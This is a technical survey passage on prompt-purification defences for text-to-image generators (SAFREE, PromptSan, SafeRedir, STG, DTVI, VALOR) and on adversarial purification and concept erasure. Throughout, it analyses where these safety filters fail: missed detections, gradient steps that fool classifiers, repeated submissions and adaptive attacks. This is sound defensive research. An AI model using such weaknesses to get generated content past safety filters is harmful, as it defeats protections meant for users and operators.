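| Concept Ablation | 65% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 95% | 91% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| SAFREE | 35% | 85% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| PurifyGen | 31% | 87% | 0.48 | 0.25 |

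The purifiers were much better at removing the style. They also changed the other artists' pictures far more than any weight edit did, although GPT-4o could still usually name the artist. When the target was the contemporary illustrator Kelly McKernan, SAFREE changed other artists' pictures (LPIPS 0.39) almost as much as McKernan's own (0.40). PurifyGen was somewhat more selective, at 0.33 for other artists and 0.44 for McKernan.

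Yoon and colleagues attribute these changes to the projected embedding that guides the denoising. SAFREE's relative threshold probably contributes, since it can flag a word even in a prompt unrelated to Van Gogh. PurifyGen compares each word with fixed lists, which may be why it changed the other pictures less. But it has to label every word risky or safe, so it also purifies neutral words that are slightly closer to the toxic list.

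These changes may not matter much to someone using a public service, because the new picture can be just as good as the old one. But altering the result when nothing was wrong is a real drawback for someone trying to reproduce or refine an earlier picture.

### The hand-written lists

PurifyGen doesn't match spellings, and Cao and colleagues describe it as working without hand-crafted keyword matching, but a person still chose the phrases that define its toxic and clean subspaces. The same is true of SAFREE's toxic subspace. However, such lists can be tailored to individual users. Yoon and colleagues point out that people differ in what they find distressing. Someone with post-traumatic stress disorder might want to avoid skyscrapers or deep-sea scenes, and SAFREE could in principle add these to the list for that person alone.

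In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) examined how much a toxic subspace depends on the phrases used to build it. They wrote 30 harmful phrases for each of seven categories, including violence, self-harm and hate. They drew separate samples from the same category and compared the resulting subspaces. With small samples, the subspaces pointed in quite different directions, so two careful people who each wrote a short list for "violence" could get noticeably different filters. Larger samples produced more similar subspaces, though no more similar than those from equally large samples for harmless categories.

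The subspaces of the seven categories also overlapped little, about as much as those of unrelated harmless topics and much less than those of different groups of dog breeds. When Park and colleagues built a subspace from six categories, it captured far less of the seventh than of those six. A list that covers sexual content and violence therefore gives limited protection against other categories, such as self-harm.

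A longer list also removes more of the embedding space. Park and colleagues estimated that a typical category of 30 phrases effectively occupies about 22 directions, and that all 210 phrases together occupy 187. Harmful phrases don't cluster around a few shared directions, so covering them all means removing a large part of the space.

Harmless concepts share some embedding directions with harmful ones. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful phrases from ordinary ones. It flagged 94.5% of unseen harmful phrases and 3.4% of ordinary ones, but also 27.0% of harmless phrases about subjects such as combat sports, medical emergencies and historical conflicts. Projection disturbed the embeddings of these phrases more than those of ordinary ones, and removing more directions increased the damage. The researchers measured embeddings, not finished pictures, and applied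 the projection to whole phrases. SAFREE and PurifyGen change only selected tokens, which should limit the damage if they select the right ones.

InGuard addresses this by removing fewer directions at a time. It has 34 hand-written concepts in English and Chinese, covering pornography, gore and five cartoon characters. A classifier first identifies the kind of risk a prompt carries, and InGuard then builds the subspace from only the relevant concepts. For a prompt about Snow White, for instance, it doesn't remove the directions for SpongeBob SquarePants or blood.

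CALM, a different method from Park and colleagues, pairs each harmful phrase with a harmless counterpart. It uses the difference between their embeddings as the direction in which to move a harmful word, and moves the word only far enough to end up slightly on the harmless side. If the pair's embeddings were $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and the prompt were just "killed", CALM would change the prompt's embedding from $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ to about $(0.665, 0.735, 0)$. This change is much smaller than SAFREE's or PurifyGen's and leaves most of the toxic part in place. During the first 30% of the denoising steps, CALM also subtracts changes to the picture that point in a harmful direction.

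In a small test with three samples of 30 prompts, CALM had an average ASR of 6.7%, compared with 45.6% for a single projection away from all the harmful phrases. The two corrections together did better than either one alone. CALM still needs a list of pairs, which a language model wrote before the experiments began, and someone had to choose the categories the pairs would cover.

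## Purifiers that use a trained classifier or act on the whole prompt

SAFREE and PurifyGen decide which words to alter by comparing embeddings with phrases written in advance. Other purifiers learn what to look for from example prompts, or check the image as it is generated. DTVI alters every token of every prompt. Prompt projection and VALOR use a language model to reword risky prompts before the text encoder processes them. None of these methods changes the generator's weights, but several need an additional trained component.

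### PromptSan

*NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a purifier called PromptSan. Both use a text classifier, a small neural network with about 1.1 million parameters that takes a prompt's CLIP embedding and outputs a probability $C$ that the prompt is harmful. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm, using prompts from an existing dataset, VISU.

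PromptSan-Modify passes a prompt on unchanged if $C$ is below a threshold $\gamma$. Otherwise it computes the loss

$$L = -\log(1-C),$$

which grows as the classifier becomes more confident of harm. The gradient of $L$ with respect to a token's embedding shows which small change to that token would raise the loss fastest. The program picks the tokens with the largest gradients, roughly a tenth of the prompt, and moves only those in the opposite direction:

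$$e_j \leftarrow e_j - \eta\,\nabla_{e_j}L,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It does this ten times.

If the classifier were linear, with a score that depends on a weighted sum $w^{\top}e$ of the embedding's entries, the gradient would be $C\,w$, so each step would subtract a small multiple of $w$. This is close to what SAFREE does, except that the direction comes from labelled examples instead of a list of phrases, and the steps shrink as the score falls. PromptSan's actual classifier isn't linear, so its direction can differ from prompt to prompt.

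The same procedure is also a standard way to fool a classifier. Small steps along a gradient can lower the score without much change in what the generator draws, and nothing in the loss prevents this. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can still be harmful after its prompt has passed the text classifier. According to the paper's text, the process ends only when the score falls below $\gamma$, but the printed algorithm takes a fixed number of steps and never checks the final score, so a very harmful prompt could reach the generator only partly purified.

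PromptSan-Suffix brings pictures into the training. It adds 20 learned embeddings, which correspond to no particular words, to the end of a harmful prompt. They start as random numbers, and the training repeats three steps:

1. The generator draws pictures from harmful prompts with the current suffix attached.
2. An image classifier scores the pictures, and its gradient identifies the ten suffix tokens with the most influence on the score.
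3. The program adjusts those ten tokens, using the text classifier's gradient.

The text classifier still determines how the tokens selected using the pictures change. In use, the classifier identifies the kind of harm and the program attaches the matching suffix. Xie and colleagues made four suffixes for one experiment, each covering a pair of categories such as violence and blood. If the classifier misses a harmful prompt, neither version of PromptSan does anything. An operator could avoid this by attaching a suffix to every prompt, and some example pictures suggest that harmless prompts would keep their content, but the researchers didn't measure this across a large set.

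In a test of PromptSan with 100 denoising steps, purifying from the first step lost some fine texture and colour, while waiting 40 steps or more left some nudity in place. Xie and colleagues therefore chose to start after 20 steps. SAFREE instead filters the prompt during the first few steps and then restores the original. Both approaches can work if an early change carries through to later steps and a somewhat later one can still change the picture.

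Combining the two versions of PromptSan, by attaching the suffix first and then modifying the tokens, left 201 exposed body parts in the images generated from the I2P prompts, compared with 38 for the suffix alone. Xie and colleagues suspect that the suffix misleads the classifier, which undermines the modification. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the modification were simply skipped, the suffix would still be there and the result should match the suffix alone. The modification may have undone some of the suffix's effect. A programming error is also possible, since the last line of the printed algorithm generates the image from the prompt without its suffix.

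### SafeRedir

PromptSan checks a prompt once, before the image is generated, whereas *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks repeatedly during denoising. (This is a different group from the one behind Latent Guard.) SafeRedir's detector takes the prompt's token embeddings, the current latent and the denoising step number. The latent and step number form a query, the token embeddings supply the keys and values, and a small classifier labels the result safe or unsafe.

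The latent can reveal a harmful picture that the prompt's wording doesn't suggest, but in the earliest steps it is almost pure noise, and a detector that used only the latent was right about half the time. Liu and colleagues compared four sets of inputs on explicitly worded prompts from the IGMU benchmark and on the adversarial prompts of MMA-Diffusion.

| Detector's inputs | IGMU, average over steps | IGMU, at least one step | MMA-Diffusion, average over steps | MMA-Diffusion, at least one step |
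|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 89.2% | 97.2% | 51.7% | 93.5% |
| Latent | 67.0% | 93.8% | 42.4% | 90.1% |
| Prompt and latent | 99.5% | 99.6% | 64.3% | 99.2% |
| Prompt, latent and step number | 99.7% | 99.98% | 74.7% | 99.6% |

SafeRedir intervenes as soon as one check returns an unsafe verdict, so the "at least one step" columns are the relevant ones. These columns make detection look more useful than it is, because they count a correct verdict near the end as much as one at the start, when the composition can still change. The two scores in the first row are also oddly different. A detector that used only a fixed prompt would give the same verdict at every step and score the same in both columns, so something else must have varied between steps.

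Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of 50 checks had an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless picture, 39% of harmless pictures would trigger the defence. The true rate should be much lower because checks on the same picture are closely related, but the detection figures for MMA-Diffusion don't measure it because that set contains only harmful prompts.

Once a check comes out unsafe, the network produces three quantities for every token: a shift $\Delta$, a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a mask $m$, which should be near 1 for harmful tokens and near 0 for the rest. The new embedding is

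$$\hat p = p + s\,\alpha\,m\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}\,\|p\|.$$

The operator sets $s$, which was 1.5 for nudity and 2 for Van Gogh's style and for churches. At full strength, a harmful token therefore moves by 1.5 to 2 times its own length, enough to replace its meaning completely. The mask protects the other words. In the paper's main text, the mask comes before the division by length, where it would almost cancel out, so a token with a mask of 0.01 would move about as far as one with a mask of 1. The appendix puts it after the division, as above.

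To train the network, Liu and colleagues needed pairs of prompts that differ only in the harmful part, such as "naked" in one and "well-clothed" in the other. GPT-4 wrote candidate pairs and people checked them. The target shift for each token is its embedding in the safe prompt minus its embedding in the unsafe one, and the target mask is 1 wherever the cosine distance between the two exceeds 0.2. The program compares embeddings position by position, but "well-clothed" takes up more tokens than "naked" and so changes the position of every later word. Unless the program realigns these words, the mask would mark many harmless ones as harmful.

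The training set has 120,000 examples, but they come from only 1,200 prompts. Half of the 600 prompt pairs are ordinary and half are adversarial, and the generator produced two pictures per prompt, with 50 steps each. Liu and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the data for validation. If they split the data by step rather than by prompt, the training and validation sets would contain steps from the same pictures, and a good validation score would be weak evidence of performance on new prompts.

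After an intervention, SafeRedir waits a set number of steps before it checks again. In the published algorithm, the altered embedding stays in place even if the next check comes out safe, so a single detection protects the rest of the run. If every check misses, the original prompt guides image generation throughout. The module takes up 50 megabytes and adds less than 1.5% to generation time.

### Safe Text embedding Guidance

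SafeRedir's detector has to learn what danger looks like in a noisy latent. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoid this by predicting the finished picture and giving the prediction to an existing image classifier. At step $t$, their method (STG for short) estimates the noise in the latent and removes all of it at once:

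$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal that remains at that step, measured by variance. The result is a rough preview. A safety function $g$ scores it, and STG moves the prompt's embedding $c$ in the direction that would raise the score:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat z_0).$$

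The generator then takes its real denoising step with the new embedding. A larger $\rho$ gives a stronger correction. To save time, one setting skips the update when the preview already scores well, and another allows updates at only some of the steps.

The safety function $g$ depends on the concept. For nudity, Na and colleagues use the negative sum of the confidence scores that NudeNet, an open nudity detector, gives for all exposed body parts. For violence, they use the negative CLIP score between the preview and a text about violence. For an artist's style, they use the CLIP score for the word "art" minus the score for the artist's name. STG needs no list of harmful words, and it can respond to a harmlessly worded prompt if the preview is harmful.

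Pushing the latent itself towards a higher safety score would be simpler than adjusting the condition. Na and colleagues tested both approaches on a toy problem with two-dimensional points, where the correct answer is known. Both worked when the safety function was proportional to the true probability of safety. When the function ranked the points correctly but had the wrong shape, pushing the points directly gave biased results, and adjusting the condition worked better. Real classifiers are more like the second case, since their scores are seldom true probabilities. The paper explains the difference with a theorem showing that, for small $\rho$, STG favours pictures that become more likely as the prompt becomes safer, so the generator's learned distribution of plausible pictures still limits the result.

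STG can only correct what its classifier recognises. If NudeNet finds nothing in the preview, its score is zero and gives STG no direction for a correction. NudeNet can check a new preview at the next step, but early misses matter more because changes can have the most effect in the early steps. Na and colleagues also use NudeNet to measure how well STG removes nudity, which favours their method, so they repeated the evaluation with a different classifier.

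The gradient must pass back through the denoising network, which takes a lot of memory. A batch of four pictures needed 45.4 GB, compared with 8.2 GB without a defence and 13.6 GB with SAFREE. The running time was 23.9–50.8 seconds, depending on the settings, compared with 15.8 seconds without a defence and 23.2 seconds with SAFREE. Storing numbers at half precision reduced the memory to 22.8 GB and the time to 14.0–35.0 seconds, with almost the same protection.

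### DTVI

Tan and colleagues expect harmful meaning to have spread beyond the harmful words in a prompt. Their method, DTVI, therefore alters the embedding of every prompt as a whole, without using a detector, and then intervenes again in the denoising network.

The text stage begins with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates groups of points with flat boundaries. Tan and colleagues trained it to tell apart harmful prompts from seven categories, the same ones as in I2P. For each pair of categories, it provides a direction that leads from one to the other. Adding up the directions that lead towards category $c$, and scaling the sum to length 1, gives that category's direction $w_c$. If $X$ is the matrix of the prompt's embeddings, with one row per token, the first operation is

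$$X' = X - \lambda\sum_{c}(Xw_c)\,w_c^{\top}.$$

At the default setting, $\lambda = 1$, this subtracts every token's component along each of the seven directions. The program then rescales $X'$ to the overall norm of $X$.

Since the classifier was trained only on harmful prompts, its direction for violence describes how violent prompts differ from sexual or hateful ones, not from harmless ones. Anything that all seven categories have in common tends to cancel out. The directions also overlap, because they add up to zero before scaling, so the formula subtracts some components more than once. If the seven directions were spread out as evenly as possible, the formula would overshoot, leaving minus one sixth of the original component.

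The second operation supplies the missing comparison with harmless text. It uses pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and the average difference between their embeddings, $\bar\delta_c$, points from safe to unsafe within each category. DTVI moves the prompt the other way:

$$X'' = X' - \frac{\lambda\,\|X\|_F}{7}\sum_{c}\bar\delta_c,$$

where $\|X\|_F$ is the overall length of $X$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A final operation limits the total change, $\Delta = X''-X$:

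$$X'' \leftarrow X + \Delta\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon\,\|X\|_F}{\|\Delta\|_F}\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

The text stage can therefore never change the prompt by more than a tenth of its length, which is a tight limit. Take the two tokens from the SAFREE example, "man" at $(0.1, 0.9, 0.4)$ and "killed" at $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, with a single harmful direction $(1,0,0)$. Leaving out the $\bar\delta_c$ step, DTVI would produce about

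$$\text{man} = (0.083,\ 0.933,\ 0.415), \qquad \text{killed} = (0.667,\ 0.622,\ 0).$$

Both "killed" and "man" lose a sixth of their harmful part, whereas SAFREE removed about nine tenths of it from "killed" and left "man" unchanged. The limit probably also explains why Tan and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ above 0.6 made little difference, while raising $\varepsilon$ kept increasing the protection but also distorted harmless pictures more.

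Much of the harmful part survives the text stage, so DTVI also acts on the features that cross-attention produces inside the denoising network. For every category, denoising step and cross-attention layer, Tan and colleagues recorded how these features differ on average between prompts with and without a harmful phrase at the end. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the direction $v_c$. During generation, DTVI changes the features $h$ to

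$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{c}\max\big(0,\ \beta\,\langle h, v_c\rangle\big)\,v_c.$$

The product $\langle h, v_c\rangle$ measures how far the features point in the harmful direction. If it is negative, DTVI makes no correction for that category. With a single category, $\beta=1$ would remove the harmful component exactly. Tan and colleagues use $\beta=2$, a value from an earlier method called CASteer, which reverses the component, so 0.5 becomes −0.5. The visual stage therefore pushes the picture away from the harmful content, whereas SAFREE's projection would only remove that content.

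A language model wrote the pairs of harmful and harmless concepts, and templates turned them into prompts. The text stage uses pairs that differ in a single attribute, while the visual stage uses pairs whose harmful version ends with an extra phrase. Obtaining the visual directions requires running the generator on these pairs and storing its features.

### Rewriting the prompt

The rewriting method from Lee and colleagues, prompt projection, looks for a safe prompt as close as possible to the original. The language model proposes several rewrites $y'$ of the prompt $y$, and the program picks the one with the lowest value of

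$$J(y') = d(y,y') + a\,\max\big(0,\ u(y')-\tau\big).$$

The distance $d$ is the angle between the two prompts' embeddings from a small sentence encoder. The risk $u$ comes from a multiple-choice question that a language model answers with A for safe or B for unsafe. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, the risk is $0.2/(0.6+0.2) = 0.25$. The operator chooses the tolerance $\tau$, and the constant $a$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The search can repeat from the best rewrite until the risk is low enough. The generator then generates the image, and a vision-language model answers the same question about it. If the image fails, the process starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

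The original prompt is always among the candidates. If its risk is within the tolerance, its distance and penalty are both zero, and no rewrite can score better. Harmless prompts therefore mostly stay unchanged, as 97.7% of the COCO captions did.

It also creates a weakness when the language model misses a harmful prompt. The image check may reject the picture, but the published algorithm then restarts from the original prompt, which the language model still rates as safe, so the search returns the same words and only the random noise changes. Lee and colleagues credit feedback from the image check for the method's resistance to adversarial prompts, but in the published algorithm that feedback never reaches the search. If every picture fails the check, the algorithm still returns the last one, though an operator could easily change it to withhold the picture.

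In *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues propose VALOR, a longer series of checks. It begins with a keyword blacklist and then compares the prompt's embedding with a list of unsafe phrases. A third check compares the prompt with a list of places and a list of acts to find harmless things that are offensive in combination, such as a nightclub act in a parliament. The last check uses a grammar parser to find negations and prohibitions. Image generators handle these badly, so a prompt that describes something as forbidden can produce a picture of it.

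If any check finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt using instructions for that type of problem. If an image checker then finds the generated image unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase to the prompt asking for an artistic illustration style and generates one more image, which the published pipeline does not check.

The accuracy of VALOR's checks depends on the language model it uses. On prompts with ambiguous intentions, VALOR missed 31% to 33% of problem cases with a model of 1.8 billion parameters, and at most 8% with any of three larger ones. Rewriting also took between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Stable Diffusion 1.4 needed 1.8 seconds per picture, so the slowest language model more than doubled the total time.

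### Selective or universal intervention

All of these methods except DTVI try to intervene only where they find a problem. Tan and colleagues object that a missed detection "results in zero protection". If a detector catches 90% of harmful prompts and the purifier neutralises 95% of those, only 85.5% end up harmless, and a better purifier could raise that figure to 90% at most.

The objection applies most directly to PromptSan, which checks a prompt only once. SafeRedir and STG keep checking while the image is generated, and prompt projection and VALOR examine the finished image, so a harmful prompt has to get past several checks. These checks may fail together, however, because SafeRedir uses the same network every time and STG uses the same image classifier.

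DTVI can also miss harmful content, even though it has no detector. Its directions cover seven categories, and harmful content that doesn't align with any of them passes through both stages with little change. The visual stage also includes a small test, since it acts only on features that point in a harmful direction. However, no single decision in DTVI switches off the entire defence.

DTVI also changes every harmless picture. On COCO captions, Tan and colleagues measured an average LPIPS of 0.43 between DTVI's pictures and the undefended model's, compared with 0.10 for SafeRedir. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, DTVI alters 99 harmless pictures for each harmful one it corrects.

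A theorem from Lee and colleagues helps to separate the unavoidable part of this cost from the rest. Let $G^*(\cdot\,|\,y)$ be the distribution of pictures that the undefended model draws for prompt $y$, and $G(\cdot\,|\,y)$ the distribution with a defence. If $u$ is the average harmfulness of those pictures on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$u(G\,|\,y)\ \ge\ u(G^*\,|\,y) - \text{TV}\big(G(\cdot\,|\,y),\,G^*(\cdot\,|\,y)\big).$$

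TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If a defence is to reduce a prompt's average harmfulness from 0.5 to 0.1, the distribution of its pictures must change by at least 0.4 in TV. But the bound holds for each prompt separately, and it requires no change for a prompt that already produces harmless pictures. The damage to harmless pictures therefore comes from not knowing which prompts are harmful, and a perfect detector would remove it.

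Zhao and colleagues compared VALOR's selective rewriting with rewriting every prompt, using a set of prompts about social norms, 63% of which were unsafe. Selective rewriting missed 11.2% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly rewrote 6.5% of the safe ones. Rewriting every prompt raised the share of safe pictures only from 96.8% to 97.3% and lowered the CLIP score only from 26.2 to 25.8. The undefended model already produced 91.5% safe pictures on this set, which left little room for a difference, so the choice may matter more on harder prompts.

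Tan and colleagues suggest that a future version of DTVI could adjust its strength to the prompt. That would spare harmless pictures, but it would require estimating the prompt's risk, and an attacker could try to keep that estimate low.

### What still needs training

None of the methods here retrain the generator. Papers on purifiers often emphasize this, but it leaves out the work that goes into the purifier itself.

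| Method | Trained or computed in advance | Ready-made parts | Input while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSan-Modify | A text classifier for each kind of harm | The generator's text encoder | Prompt |
| PromptSan-Suffix | The same classifiers, and the suffixes | An image classifier | Prompt |
| SafeRedir | A network that detects and redirects | A language model to write prompt pairs | Prompt, latent and step number |
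| DTVI | Category directions for text and for image features | A language model to write prompt pairs | Prompt and image features |
| STG | Nothing | NudeNet or CLIP | Prompt and preview of the picture |
| Prompt projection | Nothing | A language model, a sentence encoder and an image checker | Prompt and finished picture |
| VALOR | Nothing, but people write the lists and set the thresholds | A language model, a sentence encoder, a grammar parser and an image checker | Prompt and finished picture |

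Preparing SafeRedir can take longer than retraining a model. It needs 2,400 training pictures, two for each of 1,200 prompts. An A6000 card takes about 3.4 seconds to generate a 50-step picture, so generating them one at a time would take two and a quarter hours, before the network is trained. A complete ESD run takes 75 minutes. However, Liu and colleagues can attach the same trained module to several models closely related to Stable Diffusion 1.4 without repeating this work.

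SafeRedir also needs more access than its description suggests. Liu and colleagues list needing no access to the model's parameters as an advantage, but SafeRedir has to read the latent and replace the embeddings in the middle of a run. PromptSan, DTVI and STG need similar access to the generator's internal values. Only the rewriting methods can work with a service that accepts text and returns pictures.

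STG is "training-free" in that it required no new training, but it relies on NudeNet, a trained detector whose quality limits what STG can remove. For a concept without a dedicated detector, STG uses CLIP and a short text instead, which is much easier to set up but gives a vaguer signal.

The methods also differ in how much work it takes to cover a new kind of harm. PromptSan needs another classifier and perhaps another suffix, and SafeRedir needs new prompt pairs and more training. Tan and colleagues could compare SafeRedir only on sexual content, because its published versions covered no other category. In DTVI, adding an eighth category would alter the other seven text directions, since each describes how one category differs from the rest. With prompt projection, the operator may only have to edit the instructions to the language model, if the image checker recognises the new harm.

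## Why purification is expected to work on unseen prompts

Nobody can list every way of asking for a harmful picture. SAFREE and PurifyGen start from a few phrases, and their developers still expect them to handle wording that appears on no list. This expectation depends on five claims:

1. Every prompt passes through the same text encoder, however odd its wording.
2. The encoder gives similar meanings similar embeddings.
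3. A harmful concept takes up only a few directions in embedding space.
4. Removing those directions removes the harm from the picture.
5. The rest of the prompt survives.

The claim about the encoder is true by design, because words can affect the picture only through the encoder. Yoon and colleagues rely on this claim for prompts that no human can read. The other four claims are empirical, and similar ones have a longer record in research on purifying images and removing concepts from embeddings.

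### Adversarial purification of images

An attacker can make an image classifier name the wrong object by changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice. The usual defence, adversarial training, adds such altered images to the classifier's training data, but it mostly protects against the kind of alteration used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed cleaning the image before classifying it and leaving the classifier unchanged.

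Their method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary images. It adds noise $\epsilon$ to the altered image $x_a$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and the diffusion model then removes the noise. A moderate amount drowns out the attacker's faint pattern but leaves the object recognisable, and the model fills in the lost detail with something typical of ordinary images. With too little noise the pattern survives, and with too much the object disappears. The diffusion model's training involves neither the attack nor the classifier, so Nie and colleagues expected it to protect existing classifiers from attacks that nobody had anticipated.

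Their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, supported this. The table shows how often the classifier was right.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Small change to any pixel | Limited total change | Slight warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against small pixel changes | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Training against warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

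Nie and colleagues also proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and altered images more alike. But the theorem covers whole distributions under a fixed attack, so it does not rule out that someone who knows the purifier could find individual images whose alterations survive it.

In mask-and-refill purification, a program hides some of the words in a text, a language model fills the gaps with likely words, and the result goes to a classifier. A deliberately odd word tends to disappear because the language model is unlikely to produce it.

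In both cases the attacker's changes are separate from the meaning, which the purifier is designed to preserve. But in an ordinary prompt for a violent picture, the meaning is the problem. Mask-and-refill might tidy up a garbled prompt, but it isn't designed to change a fluent request for violence. Someone therefore has to specify which meanings a purifier for image generators should remove. The purifier may then cover new wording for those meanings, but it can't offer the protection from everything unforeseen that was promised for DiffPure.

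### Attackers who know about the purifier

The early results for image purifiers did not hold up well. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that earlier tests had used attacks that were too weak. An attacker usually needs to work out how small changes to the input affect the final answer. For purifiers with many steps, earlier testers had only approximated this, while Lee and Kim calculated it more directly.

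| Purifier | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

DiffPure's 46.8% is also well below the 65.2% that the best comparable adversarially trained network scored in Nie and colleagues' paper, though the two scores were measured under different attacks.

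*DiffBreak*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, disputes the explanation that purification works by returning an altered image to the range of natural ones. It argues that an attack can instead steer the diffusion model itself, so that the purifier produces the output the attacker wants. It also criticises tests that purify each image only once, because purification is random and an attacker can submit the same image again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 88%. The same calculation applies to an image generator that starts from fresh noise for every picture.

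*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers seldom restore the original input and more often smooth the attacker's changes or redirect their effect. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% against an attack from the *DiffBreak* work, while newer purifiers were substantially more robust. That test used only 64 images, with results averaged over three trials.

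The most recent results are mixed. Lin, Guo and colleagues (*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, 2026) tested purifiers on an AI agent that chooses one of five products on a shopping page, where the attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product. With a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, the agent chose correctly on 87.5% of 60 pages when the attacker did not know about the purifier, and on 57.5% when the attacker did. With a stronger setting, accuracy fell much less, from 89.2% to 80.8%, but the purifier reduced accuracy on unaltered pages by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. With simple JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. Lin and colleagues treat the figures for informed attackers as upper limits, since a better attack might lower accuracy further.

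Their experiments also tested purifiers that adjust the noise to the image. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the regions that attract the model's attention, but removing this feature made no clear difference. SSNI estimates how much noise each image needs. It was 56.7% accurate under attack, compared with 75.0% for a fixed amount of noise with the same accuracy on unaltered pages. One kind of smooth alteration barely changed SSNI's estimate, so it treated the altered photo almost like a clean one. A token-level purifier also has to decide where to act, and could fail in the same way.

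Text purifiers have had less scrutiny than image purifiers. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found no published attack that was tailored to MaskPure or DiffuseDef, two text purifiers, and had broken its target. Given what happened with images, that may only mean few people have tried.

### What LEACE proves

SAFREE's projection more closely resembles linear concept removal, which researchers developed to delete information such as gender from embeddings. An early method, INLP (iterative nullspace projection), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the directions the classifier used, and repeats the process on what remains. This can take dozens of rounds and remove a lot of unrelated information. *LEACE* (2023) used INLP to remove parts of speech from a language model's embeddings. After 20 rounds had deleted 360 directions, a classifier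 could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needed to delete only 17. It depends on a theorem about averages. Let $X$ be an embedding, and let $Z$ be 1 if it has the concept and 0 if not. No linear predictor of $Z$ can do better than a constant guess if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[X\,|\,Z=1] = \mathbb{E}[X\,|\,Z=0].$$

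One direction of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean. For any convex loss, such as the usual ones for training classifiers, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average output. If both groups have the same mean, no linear predictor can therefore achieve a lower average loss than the best predictor that gives every example the same answer.

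LEACE makes the means equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. It rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the concept, and reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept.

Neither SAFREE nor PurifyGen has this guarantee. A linear projection satisfies the theorem only if it removes the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless embedding. SAFREE removes the directions of its listed phrases, which are not guaranteed to include that difference. In the earlier example, "killed" was $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, "man" was $(0.1, 0.9, 0.4)$ and the toxic direction was $(1,0,0)$. The two words differ by $(0.7, -0.3, -0.4)$. Removing the toxic direction from both leaves a difference of $(0,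 -0.3, -0.4)$, which is 58% as long as the original, so a linear classifier could still tell them apart easily.

A purifier may not need such a strong guarantee. LEACE protects against a classifier trained after the erasure, whereas an image generator's weights are already fixed. A purifier only has to move the embedding to where that generator produces a harmless image. DTVI's text stage, for example, includes a shift that is nearly the same for every prompt. By the theorem, shifting every embedding equally erases nothing, because the two averages stay equally far apart, but it could still change what the generator produces. Success of this kind is weak evidence that the purifier would work with other generators, or on prompts whose embeddings start elsewhere.

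### Nonlinear readers and harmful combinations

The theorem also does not cover nonlinear models such as image generators. An image generator computes the keys and values linearly, but its attention weights and later layers combine them nonlinearly.

Suppose an operator wants to block pictures of people dancing at funerals or mourning at weddings. One coordinate of the embedding represents the event and the other represents the activity.

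| Prompt | Event | Activity | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancing at a funeral | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Mourning at a wedding | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| Mourning at a funeral | 1 | −1 | No |
| Dancing at a wedding | −1 | 1 | No |

Both groups have the average $(0,0)$, so LEACE would change nothing and a linear classifier trained in the usual way would learn nothing. A classifier that multiplies the two coordinates, however, gets every case right. No single word causes the harm, so there is no harmful direction to remove.

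The guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. In the example, a linear rule that blocks only the first prompt still gets three of the four right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly argues that, in rankings, a linear score can still help tell the groups apart when their averages are equal.

Information can also remain within a subgroup. Among the funeral prompts alone, the activity separates the two groups perfectly. Something like this may have happened in the LEACE experiment that removed gender from embeddings of short biographies. Before erasure, a classifier that predicted people's professions recognised them at different rates for men and women, with a typical gap of 0.198. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings raised it to 0.158. Gender was no longer linearly readable overall, but could still have been readable within a profession.

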